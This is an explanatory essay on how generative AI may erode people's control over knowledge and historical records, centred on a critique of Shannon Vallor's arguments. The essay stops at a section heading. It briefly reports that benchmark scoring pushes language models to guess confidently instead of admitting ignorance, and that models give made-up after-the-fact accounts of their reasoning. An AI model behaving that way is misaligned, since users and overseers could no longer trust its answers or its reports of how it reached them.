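# Epistemic dispossession: how generative AI may erode people's control over what they know and how history is recorded

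## How people come to know things, and what generative AI changes

Epistemic dispossession happens when a person or community loses a power over knowledge to an AI system or to those who run it. ("Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge.) The worry owes much to the philosopher Shannon Vallor. It concerns generative AI, which means programs that produce text, images or sound on request, including chatbots and search products that now answer questions in full sentences. People use these products to look things up, reason, write and summarise what others wrote. Whether people lose power over knowledge in this way depends partly on how much they had before, and nobody ever had much of it alone.

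### Knowledge from other people

People can know even their own birthday, or who their biological parents are, only with the help of others, as Lipton (1998) pointed out in *The Epistemology of Testimony*. Philosophers use the word testimony for what people learn from the say-so of others, whether from a friend's remark or a textbook. *Epistemic dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) lists things Hardwig believed without possessing the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that a faulty carburettor kept stalling his car. Hardwig thought the full list was "virtually endless". Lack of time alone would make it long. Hicks (2023), in *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy*, estimated that reading all of Wikipedia without a break would take a little under 33 years, not counting time to check any of it.

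Philosophers disagree about what entitles a hearer to believe a speaker. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the two main camps. Reductionists, who trace their view to David Hume, hold that the hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons cannot themselves rest on testimony. Non-reductionists, who trace theirs to Thomas Reid, hold that the hearer may believe what people say unless there is reason to doubt it. Reductionists have difficulty explaining why a traveller seems right to follow a stranger's directions to a hotel while knowing almost nothing about the stranger. Non-reductionists have difficulty with the anonymous blogger, whom it seems wrong to believe merely because the reader has no reason for doubt. But neither camp expects hearers to check everything for themselves, and Gelfert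 (2018) writes in *Testimony* that most philosophers in both camps agree that testimony is an important source of knowledge.

Institutions do much of the work of deciding whom to believe. For centuries Islamic scholars judged a hadith, a report of something the Prophet Muhammad said or did, by examining each link in the chain of people who had passed it down. Courts, archives, newspapers and scientific journals have their own procedures. Larry Sanger, a founder of Wikipedia, calls such things "epistemic institutions", and in a keynote, *Knowledge in an Age of Black Boxes* (2026), he counted Wikipedia and AI systems as two recent additions. A good institution checks claims so that people don't have to, and leaves a record that lets anyone with doubts retrace the checks.

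Control over what one knows is usually called epistemic agency, the ability to direct how one forms, checks and revises one's beliefs. It does not require finding out everything alone. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, argues that people can lose some of this ability while remaining free to think what they like. The paper gives the example of Claire, who grew up among racists and later learns that science does not support her old beliefs. She is free to change her mind, but doing so becomes harder if her social media feed carries only voices that agree with those beliefs, or if an AI system shows her a correlation between skin colour and success without explaining its causes. Coeckelbergh also argues that agency is never purely individual, because people form beliefs inside a community.

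*Althea* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, adopts a strict definition of epistemic agency from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, in which people must be the causal source of their own judgments. On this view, a system that gives people a correct verdict replaces their agency instead of supporting it. Taken strictly, this definition would count even reading a train timetable as a small loss of agency. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) uses a definition that better fits a world where people rely on testimony. It defines agency as the capacity to adjust how far one defers, and to inspect and contest what one receives. A patient who cannot read a scan still has agency in this sense if they can question someone about it and get a second opinion.

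Generative AI may affect four powers people have over what they know. People can choose and check their sources. They can draw conclusions by reasoning from what they find. They can keep up the skills that searching and reasoning require, which fade or never develop without use. And they can contribute to the record of the past by writing things down, correcting what others wrote, and deciding what to preserve. This last power belongs to communities at least as much as to individuals, since a single person rarely keeps an archive going.

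### How a language model produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to produce likely continuations. They collect web pages, books and computer code and split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a passage, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. A training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that did come next and slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make that token more probable. It repeats this across the whole collection. What the model has learned is spread across those numbers, so there is usually no way to trace a sentence it produces to a particular page.

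A model at this stage mostly just continues text. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers, on tasks with checkable results such as mathematics and programming, and on the judgments of people who rate its responses. This training teaches it to answer questions. It can also bias the answers, because human raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them, a finding that *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites as one source of false answers. When a user types a question, the model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks a token, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

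Nothing in that cycle requires the answer to be true. False sentences can be as fluent as true ones, and engineers call the plausible false ones hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that some hallucinations follow from the statistics of training, even if the training text contains no errors. Their result applies to arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, and to calibrated models, whose probabilities roughly match the frequencies in the data. For such a model, the probability of a hallucination is close to the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text.

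The reasoning rests on an old statistical estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, that uses the share of things seen exactly once to indicate how much remains unseen. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once, for example, should expect to find many more. If a fifth of the facts of some kind appear once in the training text, a calibrated model has to leave about a fifth of its probability for facts of that kind that were not in the text. Training gives it no way to tell the true ones from the far more numerous ones that are merely plausible, so it is especially prone to error on obscure facts. Kalai and Vempala found no such statistical pressure for facts that appear repeatedly, or for systematic ones like arithmetic.

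Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the standard tests discourage this. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A model tuned to such tests will therefore guess. If the tests deducted a point for each wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above one half. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the dominant tests are scored.

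Two years of rapid improvement in other areas did little to stop AI models from inventing the names of software packages, the ready-made components that programmers install. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models and reports that between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. The best model in a 2024 study had scored 3.59%. Package names are a narrow test, however, and Google and OpenAI have released stronger models since the newer study.

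Some critics go further and blame the design of generative AI itself. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) introduces the word "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation, so that users get answers without exercising judgment. This fairly describes a risk to users, but the paper's claim that generative systems have no internal way to test a claim looks too strong. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Products could show those signals to users.

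### What an answer engine adds

A model working from its training alone has no sources to show. An answer engine is a search product or chatbot that searches for sources but returns a written answer instead of a list of them. The software turns the question into one or more queries, runs them against an index of web pages, selects some passages and places them in the model's input beside the question. The model then writes a summary, usually with links. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It helps most with obscure facts, because the page that mentions them is now in the input.

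Web search also introduces new ways for a chatbot to fail. The search may miss the best page or pick a poor one. The model may merge two events with similar names, fill a gap in the retrieved passages with something plausible from its training, or link a sentence to a page that does not support it. Many chatbots search only for some questions, so an answer may have no sources.

The larger change is that software, rather than the reader, now compares the sources. A results page lists several sources and leaves the reader to weigh them. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) describes the move from such lists to a single synthesis as a transfer of epistemic agency. Ranked lists were never neutral, because Google's software set the order and many readers stopped at the top results. But an answer engine makes a further selection that the reader does not make. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit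 of the written answers that Google places above its results, reports that 29.8% of the cited websites were missing from the first page of results for the same search. The cited sites were, on average, more credible than the ones on that page, so the selection may well be a good one.

Companies also select sources differently. In the Chinese-language answers examined in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026), one website made up 27.1% of all source appearances on Baidu, the Chinese search company, compared with 6.6% for the top site on Google.

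### How many people use these products

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on September 29. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported on October 28, 2026 that its Gemini chatbot app had passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. Google's AI Overviews, the written answers that appear above search results unless a user opts out, reach more people still, with 2.5 billion monthly users according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). AI Mode, a conversational form of Google search, had passed a billion monthly users by July, according to Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026).

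These totals overlap, and weekly counts cannot be compared directly with monthly ones. They also reveal little about how people use what they read. Google says that its AI search features send billions of clicks to websites every week, so some readers do go on to the sources. But Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) reports that 63% of users speak to the app, and spoken answers are poorly suited to listing links. *Althea* cites an analysis of 250,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in which Claude was actively teaching in two-thirds of cases. The analysis did not establish whether users understood more afterwards or had only let the chatbot think for them. Even so, Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, treats asking a chatbot as a routine step for many people when they have a question.

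### A question about a town's history

Suppose a woman has heard that the mill in her town burned down in 1911 and asks a chatbot what happened. It replies in one clear paragraph that a worker's carelessness started the fire in the boiler room, that seven people died, and that the owner rebuilt within a year. The only pages about the fire on the web are a history that the mill company commissioned for its centenary and a short article by a local society. The inquest file and the newspaper reports are in the county archive, and nobody has scanned them.

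Her control is in question before she reads a word. If the chatbot answered without searching, the figure of seven deaths may be made up, because a fact like this appears once or never in training text. She can ask where the number comes from. If the chatbot did search, it could find only what is online, and it may have presented the company's version as plain fact. The chatbot could also increase her control. If she asked what records a fatal factory fire would have left in 1911, it might well mention an inquest, which she would never have thought of, and suggest which archive to try.

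A link to a source helps her check an answer only if she opens it. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a product that merely signals that its answer has sources may give false reassurance, while one that requires constant checking burdens its users. Asking the chatbot to explain its answer is a weak substitute for reading the source. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested different aids for judging what an AI tool had extracted from documents, and people who saw explanations written by a language model became less likely to notice errors. She doesn't have to do all the checking herself, since she could ask the archivist, and ask how the archivist knows.

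Suppose she does go to the archive and finds that the inquest file mentions a locked door. She now has two conflicting accounts of why people died, one of them from the company that owned the door. She weighs them herself, though she might use the chatbot to set out what each account would explain. She has also learned how to use a newspaper index, which will make the next question easier. If she had stopped at the chatbot's paragraph, she would have had an answer sooner but wouldn't have practised finding one herself.

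What she does afterwards affects other people. She may paste the chatbot's paragraph into the town's history page, where an answer engine can retrieve it for the next person who asks. The story of the careless worker will then appear to have two sources. Or she may post a scan of the inquest file, along with what her grandmother used to say about the door.

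## Shannon Vallor's argument

A person who stops at the chatbot's paragraph about the mill fire gets an answer but misses some practice at working one out. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh and a former AI ethicist at Google, thinks that a society that does this often enough will lose much of its ability to think and to tell its own story. She made an early version of this argument in 2013, about soldiers and automated weapons.

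### Whose phrase it is

A search found no instance of Vallor herself using the phrase "epistemic dispossession". The closest wording found is in the abstract for her talk *The AI Mirror*, dated November 24, 2025, which shares its main title with her 2024 book. There she calls for "stronger medicine" than AI companies' technical fixes to prevent "our cognitive and psychological dispossession". The harms she lists range from cognitive deskilling to delusions and suicides, so her concern extends beyond knowledge.

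Two months earlier, she had come closer to the idea without using the word. In Fifth Avenue Presbyterian Church's interview *The Future’s Not Written* (2025), she asked who benefits when people hand over their power to think and act to a tool that Google, OpenAI, Meta or a government can control. Quoting her takes some care because You On AI's *Shannon Vallor — On AI* is a ten-chapter text in which an AI model, Opus 4.6, simulates her way of thinking. A note to the reader discloses that she neither wrote nor endorsed it.

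### From soldiers to chatbots

In *The Future of Military Virtue*, Vallor (2013) warned that automated weapons and cyber systems could lead to a "moral deskilling" of the military profession. She thought the risk would remain even under "human on the loop" rules, which have a person supervise the machine and step in if necessary. That seems right, since a supervisor who rarely has to make decisions gets little practice at it.

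Vallor (2015), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, extended the worry to civilians, looking at new media and social robots as well as weapons. She borrowed from a debate among sociologists about factory automation, which made the skills of machinists and artisans less valuable while creating demand for new skills in engineering and office work. She suggested that moral skills might follow the same mixed pattern. She thought technology could also improve people's moral skills and did not predict a decline, but she saw no market or cultural forces pushing technology in that direction.

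Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, objects to Vallor's focus on individuals, arguing that ethical deskilling most likely happens because institutions change in what they can do, rather than because individuals fail to develop the right traits. An army of humane officers can still lose the ability to investigate a bad strike if none of them can find out how the software picked the target. The objection also applies to knowledge. A newspaper that dismisses its fact-checkers loses some of its ability to verify what it publishes, however sharp its remaining reporters are.

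Vallor's chapter *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017) is about judgment at work. In the past, automation eventually created new and richer kinds of work for people. Vallor argued that existing political and economic conditions might break this pattern, and that machine expertise, "or the semblance of it", would look like a convenient substitute for human wisdom.

OpenAI's language model GPT-3 prompted Vallor to ask, in *The Thoughts The Civilized Keep* (2021), what thinking is for. Her title is a reply to the mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who wrote in 1911 that civilization advances as people learn to do more things without thinking about them. Vallor agreed up to a point. She had lived through the panic over pocket calculators in schools and supported their use. But she wanted to know which thoughts people should keep for themselves once machines could also generate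 scientific hypotheses, shape policy and produce art.

Vallor argued that GPT-3 lacked understanding, which she described as "not an act but a labor" that people carry on together all their lives. Her example was an essay on whether AI can be conscious, which GPT-3 wrote when prompted by the philosopher Raphaël Millière. The model reversed its position every few sentences. A human author has to reconcile a position with their other beliefs and defend it against other people's questions, and this is the labor Vallor means. Current models seldom contradict themselves so plainly, but she expected that improvement. She predicted that steadier and more capable systems would make machine decision-making more attractive, especially if the alternative was a public lost in conspiracy theories. She worried that by the time machines could really understand, people might no longer be able to think alongside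 them.

Vallor (2024) makes the argument at book length in *The AI Mirror*. Her inaugural lecture at Edinburgh that October, *In a Mirror, Dimly*, connects the parts of the argument most clearly.

From May 2024 on, she also wrote and spoke about how AI changes people's picture of themselves. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (Vallor, 2024), she recalls asking Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, how a system without empathy or self-reflection becomes superhuman merely by solving problems faster. She told Nautilus, a science magazine, that after each such talk someone comes up to agree that AI has no mind, and adds that people are only matching patterns too. Someone who believes this has little reason to object when a better pattern-matcher takes over. Darwin College's preview of her February 2025 lecture in Cambridge describes her view that people increasingly understand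 themselves through metaphors of code. These claims are plausible, but she supports them mostly with anecdotes.

### The mirror and the catapult

Vallor proposes comparing AI to a mirror rather than to a mind. A glass mirror needs a polished surface and light to produce an image. In her comparison, the surface is the learning algorithm and the model it shapes, the light is data, and the image is the chatbot's answer, a composite of what people put in. Light doesn't change ordinary glass, so she asks her audience to imagine glass that light slowly polishes, which reflects better the more light it receives. Data in the form of text and pictures that people made polishes the surface, and the user's question is new light falling on it once it is finished.

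Vallor says that a reflection of a mind does not think, just as a reflection of a flame does not burn. In her view, there is no more thinking behind an AI's correct answer than there was behind Google's AI Overview advising people to eat one rock a day. AI mirrors are still useful because they can magnify faint patterns, such as early signs of cancer in medical data. They can also distort, and she showed her audience pictures that the image generator Stable Diffusion had made for the prompt "CEO", none of which included a woman.

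The mirror comparison explains well why fluent writing is poor evidence of an inner life, but it is less helpful for judging the writing itself. A reflected flame gives no heat, but a correct sum is still correct in a mirror, though reversed, and an argument may be more like the sum. The comparison also fits part of the training badly. When developers train a model on mathematics or programming tasks with checkable results, a program marks the model's own attempts and the training procedure adjusts the model accordingly, so much of what the model learns from did not come from a person.

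Vallor's other comparison is about skill. Her 2021 essay described each task GPT-3 performed as a fresh leap with no history behind it, as if a catapult had flung someone onto the flanks of Everest. In the 2024 lecture, she remembered the line differently, with the catapult flinging a robot onto the summit. In this version, the robot sometimes misses widely, so nobody should hire it as a guide. She also added a person who rides to the top on the robot's back and learns nothing about the mountain.

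The 2021 version concerns something the machine lacks. Introducing the passenger shifts her argument to what the user fails to gain, because the passenger learns nothing even if the robot never misses.

### The argument set out

Vallor never sets out her argument as a list of premises, but the lecture supports this reconstruction:

1. Generative AI recombines patterns from past data and cannot produce anything radically new.
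2. Thinking is a skill, and people keep it alive by practising it with one another.
3. Companies sell AI products for their efficiency, and the products fill the time and attention that practice needs with ready answers.
4. People hold on to their past, and open up their future, by telling their own stories.

Vallor concludes that people who hand their thinking and storytelling to AI lose a power, and in return get a future that repeats the past. Either conclusion could be true without the other, because the first depends on her claims about people and the products that companies sell them, while the second depends on her claim about what models can do.

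### Does AI only look backward?

Vallor told Nautilus that these machines "just recirculate the same patterns and shapes with slight statistical variations". In the lecture she called them rear-view mirrors. She acknowledged that their output can surprise people and attributed this to the temperature setting, which controls how readily the software picks less probable words. She said a higher temperature produces wilder guesses from the same data.

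Her own evidence was slight. She asked language models to name styles of art that nobody had invented yet, and they offered bio-sculpture and multi-sensory art, which already exist. She asked a GPT model what kinds of stories nobody had written, and it suggested familiar themes. She told her audience that the story test took her ten minutes. She reported no comparison with people, most of whom would probably also name something that exists.

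Mathematics is a harder test, because a proof of an open conjecture is new by definition and a computer can check it. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

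On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. Aaronson (2026) discussed them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The proofs concern the permanent, a number computed from a square grid of numbers by multiplying and adding entries. They show that any general method for computing it with only addition and multiplication needs a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. The local smoothing and VP ≠ VNP proofs all have versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

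Vallor said in the lecture that models cannot "think their way out of a paper bag" unless its shape was already in their training data. But the models had no existing proof of either result to copy. The proofs may recombine known techniques, as a defender of her view could reply, but so do most proofs by people. If recombination covers everything that follows from known axioms and methods, human mathematicians only look backward too. A narrower definition, repeating old patterns with slight variations, does not describe these proofs.

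The Prindle Institute's *The Value of Human-Made Goods* takes the year's mathematics as evidence that AI is exceptional at "mimicking human achievement". One of its examples is an Anthropic employee's recent claim to have found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. But no human had a proof for a model to mimic. *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026), a statistician's talk, may offer a better description by treating generative AI as information retrieval and synthesis, since a synthesis can contain something that was in none of its sources.

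One of Vallor's own examples had already weakened the claim. Answering questions after the lecture, she praised AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, for solving a problem that might otherwise have taken people decades or centuries. AlphaFold is not a generative tool like ChatGPT, as she noted, but it is still a model that learned from past data and produced new knowledge.

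The proofs don't test a narrower claim, that a model can't make the sort of choice people made when they posed the local smoothing problem and decided it was worth solving. Vallor cares most about that sort of choice. She told her audience that, as a bored only child, she tried to learn her mother's guitar, which became important to her because she had chosen it. What a child or a country does next depends partly on choice, unlike whether a conjecture follows from the axioms. But this narrower claim is much harder to check, and the part of Vallor's view that mathematicians could check turned out to be wrong, which should lower confidence in the rest of what she says about the limits of models.

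The verdict affects Vallor's reputation as well as her argument. Ten months before the local smoothing proof, Lee (2025), in *Jaehoon Lee reviews The AI Mirror*, called the contrast between backward-facing machines and future-oriented people her "most original and consequential claim".

The loss of power doesn't depend on models repeating old patterns. In the lecture, Vallor called a next generation of reliable models the worst case because they could do the work of a mind without the "unpredictable freedom of thinking". The more reliably a model succeeds, the more reason people have to let it think for them. The 2026 proofs therefore weaken her forecast of a future stuck in old patterns but strengthen the temptation to stop thinking. Everyday answers might still lean towards what is common even if models can do something new on hard problems, but showing this would require evidence about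 how people's writing and ideas change.

### Thinking as a skill

Vallor takes the phrase "space of reasons" from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who used it for justifying, and being able to justify, what one says. She stresses that people do this together. Someone makes a claim, someone else objects, and the first person finds a better reason or gives up the claim. She adds that thinking needs room, as limbs need room to move, and that questions keep that room open. Like climbing, thinking also takes repeated practice, which prepares people for problems nobody has faced before.

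Most people would agree that reasoning improves with practice, but it is harder to decide which practice matters. Vallor was happy to leave long division to calculators, even though it is also practice. Her 2021 essay ends by repeating the question in its title and doesn't list the thoughts people should keep. In the discussion after the lecture, she came closer to a rule. She said people should need an argument for giving a task to AI, and that the argument is strongest when the task is important and they cannot do it themselves. This works better as a default than as a strict test, which would rule out using calculators for long division.

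Vallor also cited an *Atlantic* article by Rose Horowitch about professors who believe that many students at elite colleges can no longer read a whole book. The article reports the professors' impressions and attributes the problem to digital media in general. Experiments on skill are better evidence than professors' memories or the example of mountaineering.

Reviewers have questioned whether machines stand outside the space of reasons. Hudson (2025), in *Shannon Vallor's The AI Mirror*, points to ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a therapist and gave users an intense feeling of being heard and understood. Hudson asks what more the space of reasons could require, but it requires much more, since ELIZA could not defend a single claim. Hudson makes a stronger point in observing that justifying what one says sounds like something language models can do. Beisbart, too, leaves open whether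 AI could become an epistemic agent in its own right.

Vallor replies that the justifications are fake. She told Nautilus that when someone asks a model how it reached a conclusion, the model generates a made-up chain of thought after the fact. This is a serious problem when the real cause of a decision matters. Someone whose bank refuses them a loan wants to know the actual reason, and a plausible story doesn't help. Hudson reports that Vallor makes a related point about power in her book, where she argues that opaque systems give those who use them an "accountability shield".

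But a justification need not retrace how someone arrived at a belief. Mathematicians often publish proofs that leave out months of false starts, and readers accept the proofs because each step follows. A model's proof in Lean can be accepted for the same reason, whatever went on inside the model. The robot on the summit has then also provided a sound route up. Her objection also applies less clearly to models that write out steps before they answer, such as OpenAI's o1, which her interviewer raised. Each written step becomes input for the next, though the steps may still leave out what influenced the answer.

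If machines can give good reasons, people can argue with them and get better at arguing, or they can accept the reasons without arguing. People who do the latter don't get that practice, so Vallor's claim about skill holds as long as this habit is common.

### Ready answers, and products that could ask questions

In the lecture, Vallor called current AI products a "mental space filling machine". When a user asks one what *Moby-Dick* is about, or how to repair a friendship, it replies at once in a confident tone. She said a model is unlikely to reply "I don't really know" or "why don't you tell me?" unless the user has told it to. This fits the finding by Kalai and colleagues that standard tests reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

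Vallor blames the market, because companies want to get from data to a decision in three seconds rather than three weeks. Removing people from the process also removes the chance that they will question the task. A team that talks a problem over may decide that it is the wrong problem, or that the profitable solution is unethical. Vallor told Nautilus that a leader in the field thought she was bad at maths when she tried to explain that justice has no mathematical solution, because people's values conflict and they have to negotiate.

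Vallor grants that AI tools "can absolutely be designed" to keep questions open. Developers could train a model to ask users questions or to show them unfamiliar approaches to a problem. She says that most current products don't do this, and that few people have the skills, time and permission to adapt them.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* also warns that finished answers leave users passive and turn knowing "from a process to a product", but it attributes the problem to the architecture of generative systems. On that account, a better-designed chatbot would not fix it. Vallor's concession implies that better design might, and that companies, schools and governments could demand it. Her claim about efficiency therefore describes what companies had chosen to build and sell by October 2024, and it may stop being true.

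It may already have been too broad. Adapting a chatbot no longer takes much skill, because a user can tell it to ask questions and withhold the answer. Efficient answers can also prompt thought. One of Vallor's examples of space-filling is a request for the strongest and weakest arguments against term limits for judges. Someone who reads both lists may have more to think about. The effect depends on how often people do go on thinking, which can't be inferred from the speed of the answer or the company's sales pitch.

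Vallor might reply that people rarely spend saved time thinking. She compares digital life to the video game Tetris, with every gap filled as soon as it opens. She argues that phones and social media had taken over people's empty hours before chatbots arrived, so people will probably spend an hour that AI saves on more content. That is a reasonable guess about many hours, but a nurse or a parent might use the hour for something that matters more than the task they gave up.

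### Who tells the story

Vallor draws on philosophers such as Paul Ricoeur, who held that people become stable selves by telling the story of their lives. She extends this to communities and says that without stories "there is no history, only disconnected events". To explain how stories bear on the future, she turns to the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who described human life as a task of "auto-fabrication", or making oneself by choosing among open possibilities. People use their stories to decide how much of the past to carry forward.

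In the lecture, she described companies selling tools that would turn a family holiday into a diary entry, and schools where machines would increasingly tell, read and criticise the stories of history and literature. In the version published in *In a Mirror, Dimly* (Vallor, 2025), she concedes that telling one's own story can be painful, risky or tedious, and asks what people lose by giving the task to machines.

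People have long let others tell their stories. Kings employed chroniclers, politicians hire ghostwriters, and most communities leave much of their history to a few historians. If delegation alone took away the power to tell one's story, hardly anyone would ever have had it. Vallor answers that an AI storyteller has nothing at stake because it has no future to make for itself. But a stake in the story does not make someone a good teller of it. A mill company that commissions its own centenary history has plenty at stake, for example, which is why a careful reader would also want to see any inquest records.

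The claim is stronger if it concerns people's ability to challenge what others write about them. A town can let others write its history and keep its power, as long as its people can still read the records, dispute the account and publish another. They lose that power when too few of them know how to do this, or when nobody reads what they publish. This version doesn't need Ricoeur's theory of the self, and it doesn't treat the labour of writing as good for everyone. A person who struggles to write, or who writes in a second language, may need a chatbot's help to tell the story.

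An audience member whose doctoral research was about decolonising Western ideas of knowledge asked whether AI could help with that work even though its answers tend to be Eurocentric. Vallor said it could, stressing the word "help". A teacher could ask a model for ideas about a syllabus, but a teacher who lets it build the whole course may end up with a decolonised reading list without understanding why it matters. This distinction seems sensible, and it again attributes the loss to how people use the tool.

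Vallor's most literal example of taking, also from the discussion, is publicly funded research. Citizens pay for the research, she said, and AI companies absorb the data, turn it into a private product and sell it back at whatever price they choose. The original papers still exist, so the public keeps the knowledge, but it may lose control over how most people reach it. This is a problem of ownership, and it could happen even if nobody's skills declined. Skills could also decline even with a free chatbot run by a public library. Vallor often doesn't separate the two problems, as when she says that AI will steal the future, then corrects herself and says that AI will be "the thieves' tools".

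### What reviewers made of the book

Hudson calls *The AI Mirror* a useful introduction, accepts that generative AI is typically opaque, and thinks Vallor's moral concerns deserve a wider hearing. But Hudson considers language models highly intelligent and expects developers to keep looking for better data, since their products depend on it. On this view, the biases Vallor describes are partly problems that companies have reason to fix. Hudson also complains that Vallor hides complicated moral and political questions by portraying Silicon Valley's leaders as villains. The complaint has some force, because Vallor's argument about efficiency is just as strong if everyone involved has good intentions. For example, a hospital manager who wants shorter queues can remove the time for second thoughts without wanting to control anyone.

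Lee praises the book's clarity and its defence of judgment and moral imagination, but finds that its advice on policy and design sometimes lacks concrete proposals. This gap matters because much depends on Vallor's concession that companies could build better tools. If the trouble lies in how companies design and sell AI, readers need to know what a better product would do and who would pay for it.

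Vallor's later answers describe what she hopes for more than how to achieve it. She told Nautilus that she wants AI to keep advancing in medicine, energy and agriculture under wise direction. In the Fifth Avenue Presbyterian Church interview, she borrowed an example from the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who thought that the microwave oven had revived cooking as a social art because people found it dull to press a button for a meal. She hopes for a similar revival of human creativity and judgment. Cooking had an advantage, though, because anyone could taste the difference between a microwaved meal and a good one, whereas a reader may never notice what is missing from a fluent, mostly accurate paragraph about a fire in 1911.

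## What counts as dispossession

Vallor complains that AI companies sell people's own work back to them and that people who rely on the products lose the ability to think for themselves. Both sound like dispossession, but without a definition the word could describe almost any change in how people learn things.

### A working definition

The definition used from here on is a working one, and none of the authors discussed below proposed it. Epistemic dispossession occurs when four conditions hold:

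1. A person or community held a power over knowledge, such as the ability to check a source or correct a record.
2. They lose some or all of that power.
3. The power passes to another party, here an AI system or the people who run it.
4. They did not freely choose the loss, or they chose a convenience and now cannot contest or undo its effects.

Suppose the town whose mill burned down has a history society, and its members know the county archive well. For decades, people have brought them questions about the town. Then residents start asking a chatbot instead, the society closes for lack of members, and a company in another country decides which account of the fire most people read. This is dispossession because the company has gained control over what the town can find out, without the town's agreement and with no procedure for objections. If a flood had destroyed the archive, the town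 might have lost even more knowledge, but it would not have been dispossessed, because nobody else would have gained that control.

The company can determine which account of the fire people read without acquiring the society's skills or employing anyone who knows what an inquest is.

The condition about choice is the hardest to get right. Permanent loss isn't enough, because anyone who sells a house gives it up for good, and nobody thinks of the seller as a victim. But people who start using a chatbot usually decide, many times over, to save ten minutes, and seldom decide to give up a skill or close a society. If they later can't get back what they gave up, it makes sense to say that they never chose to lose it. Someone who understood that the loss would be permanent and accepted it has no such complaint.

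*Epistemic Dispossession in Platform Capitalism* (Kwok, 2025) uses the term more narrowly than this report does, for a structural injustice in which digital platforms extract, suppress or appropriate the knowledge, data and communication of marginalised groups. These groups lose both epistemic agency and the benefits of what they produced. Kwok analyses the injustice through the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's five forms of oppression: exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness, cultural imperialism and violence.

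The working definition covers prosperous towns and whole professions as well as marginalised groups, because any of them could lose control of their knowledge. It also leaves open whether the loss is unjust. For example, a clerk might be the only person able to find anything in a county's land records, and charge for the service. An AI index that let anyone search the records would take this power away without the clerk's consent, but most people would be glad.

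### Land, industries and data

Political economists have long written about dispossession, usually meaning the loss of land. In *Capital Volume One*, Marx wrote that most people in fifteenth-century England were free peasant proprietors. *Primitive accumulation* (2009), a summary of this part of his theory, quotes his account that the yeomanry, or independent peasants, had disappeared by about 1750, and the last of the labourers' common land by the 1790s. Marx set aside the purely economic causes to focus on force, in which he included the laws that enclosed the commons.

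A family with the right to graze a cow on the common had milk without earning wages. Once a landowner fenced the common, the family had to work for someone else and buy milk. Enclosure took something from people and made them dependent on those who had it. Of these two effects, dependence applies better to knowledge. For example, a town that can no longer use its own archive has to rely on whoever supplies the answers.

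The geographer David Harvey gave the idea its modern name, "accumulation by dispossession". In *The 'New' Imperialism*, Harvey (2004) treats it as a continuing part of capitalism as well as its origin. He argues that throughout that history, owners have increased their capital both by profiting from workers through purely economic pressure and by taking assets through violence, predation and expropriation. In Logos' *A Conversation With David Harvey*, his examples include the British Empire's taking of resources and destruction of Indian industries. Destroying an industry is closer to Vallor's worry about skill than fencing a field is, because a trade is hard to restart once its workers have scattered, even if someone returns their tools.

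In *AI's Colonial Reckoning*, the communications scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias (2026) reduce colonialism to two principles: a drive to seize assets around the world for the benefit of an elite, and a way of thinking that justifies the seizure. They see both in companies that treat almost everything artists, musicians and writers create as fair game for training language models. They also point to the land and natural resources that AI infrastructure consumes.

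The historian Quinn Slobodian objects that "colonialism" is at most a loose metaphor here and distracts from ordinary capitalism: "Capitalism is not dead, nor do we live in literal empires." Couldry and Mejias agree that capitalism still organises the world economy, and say they are tracing the continuities with colonialism that led to its present stage. *Theorising Digital Dispossession* also finds data colonialism inadequate as a theory and builds on Harvey instead.

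This disagreement is mostly about which history best explains the companies, and a company could take the same books for the same purpose under either description. Couldry and Mejias make a reasonable case that a few firms have taken a great deal, but they focus on what goes into a model and say little about whether the people who use it lose anything. Copying a book for training also differs from enclosing a common, because the author still has the book.

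### What copying takes

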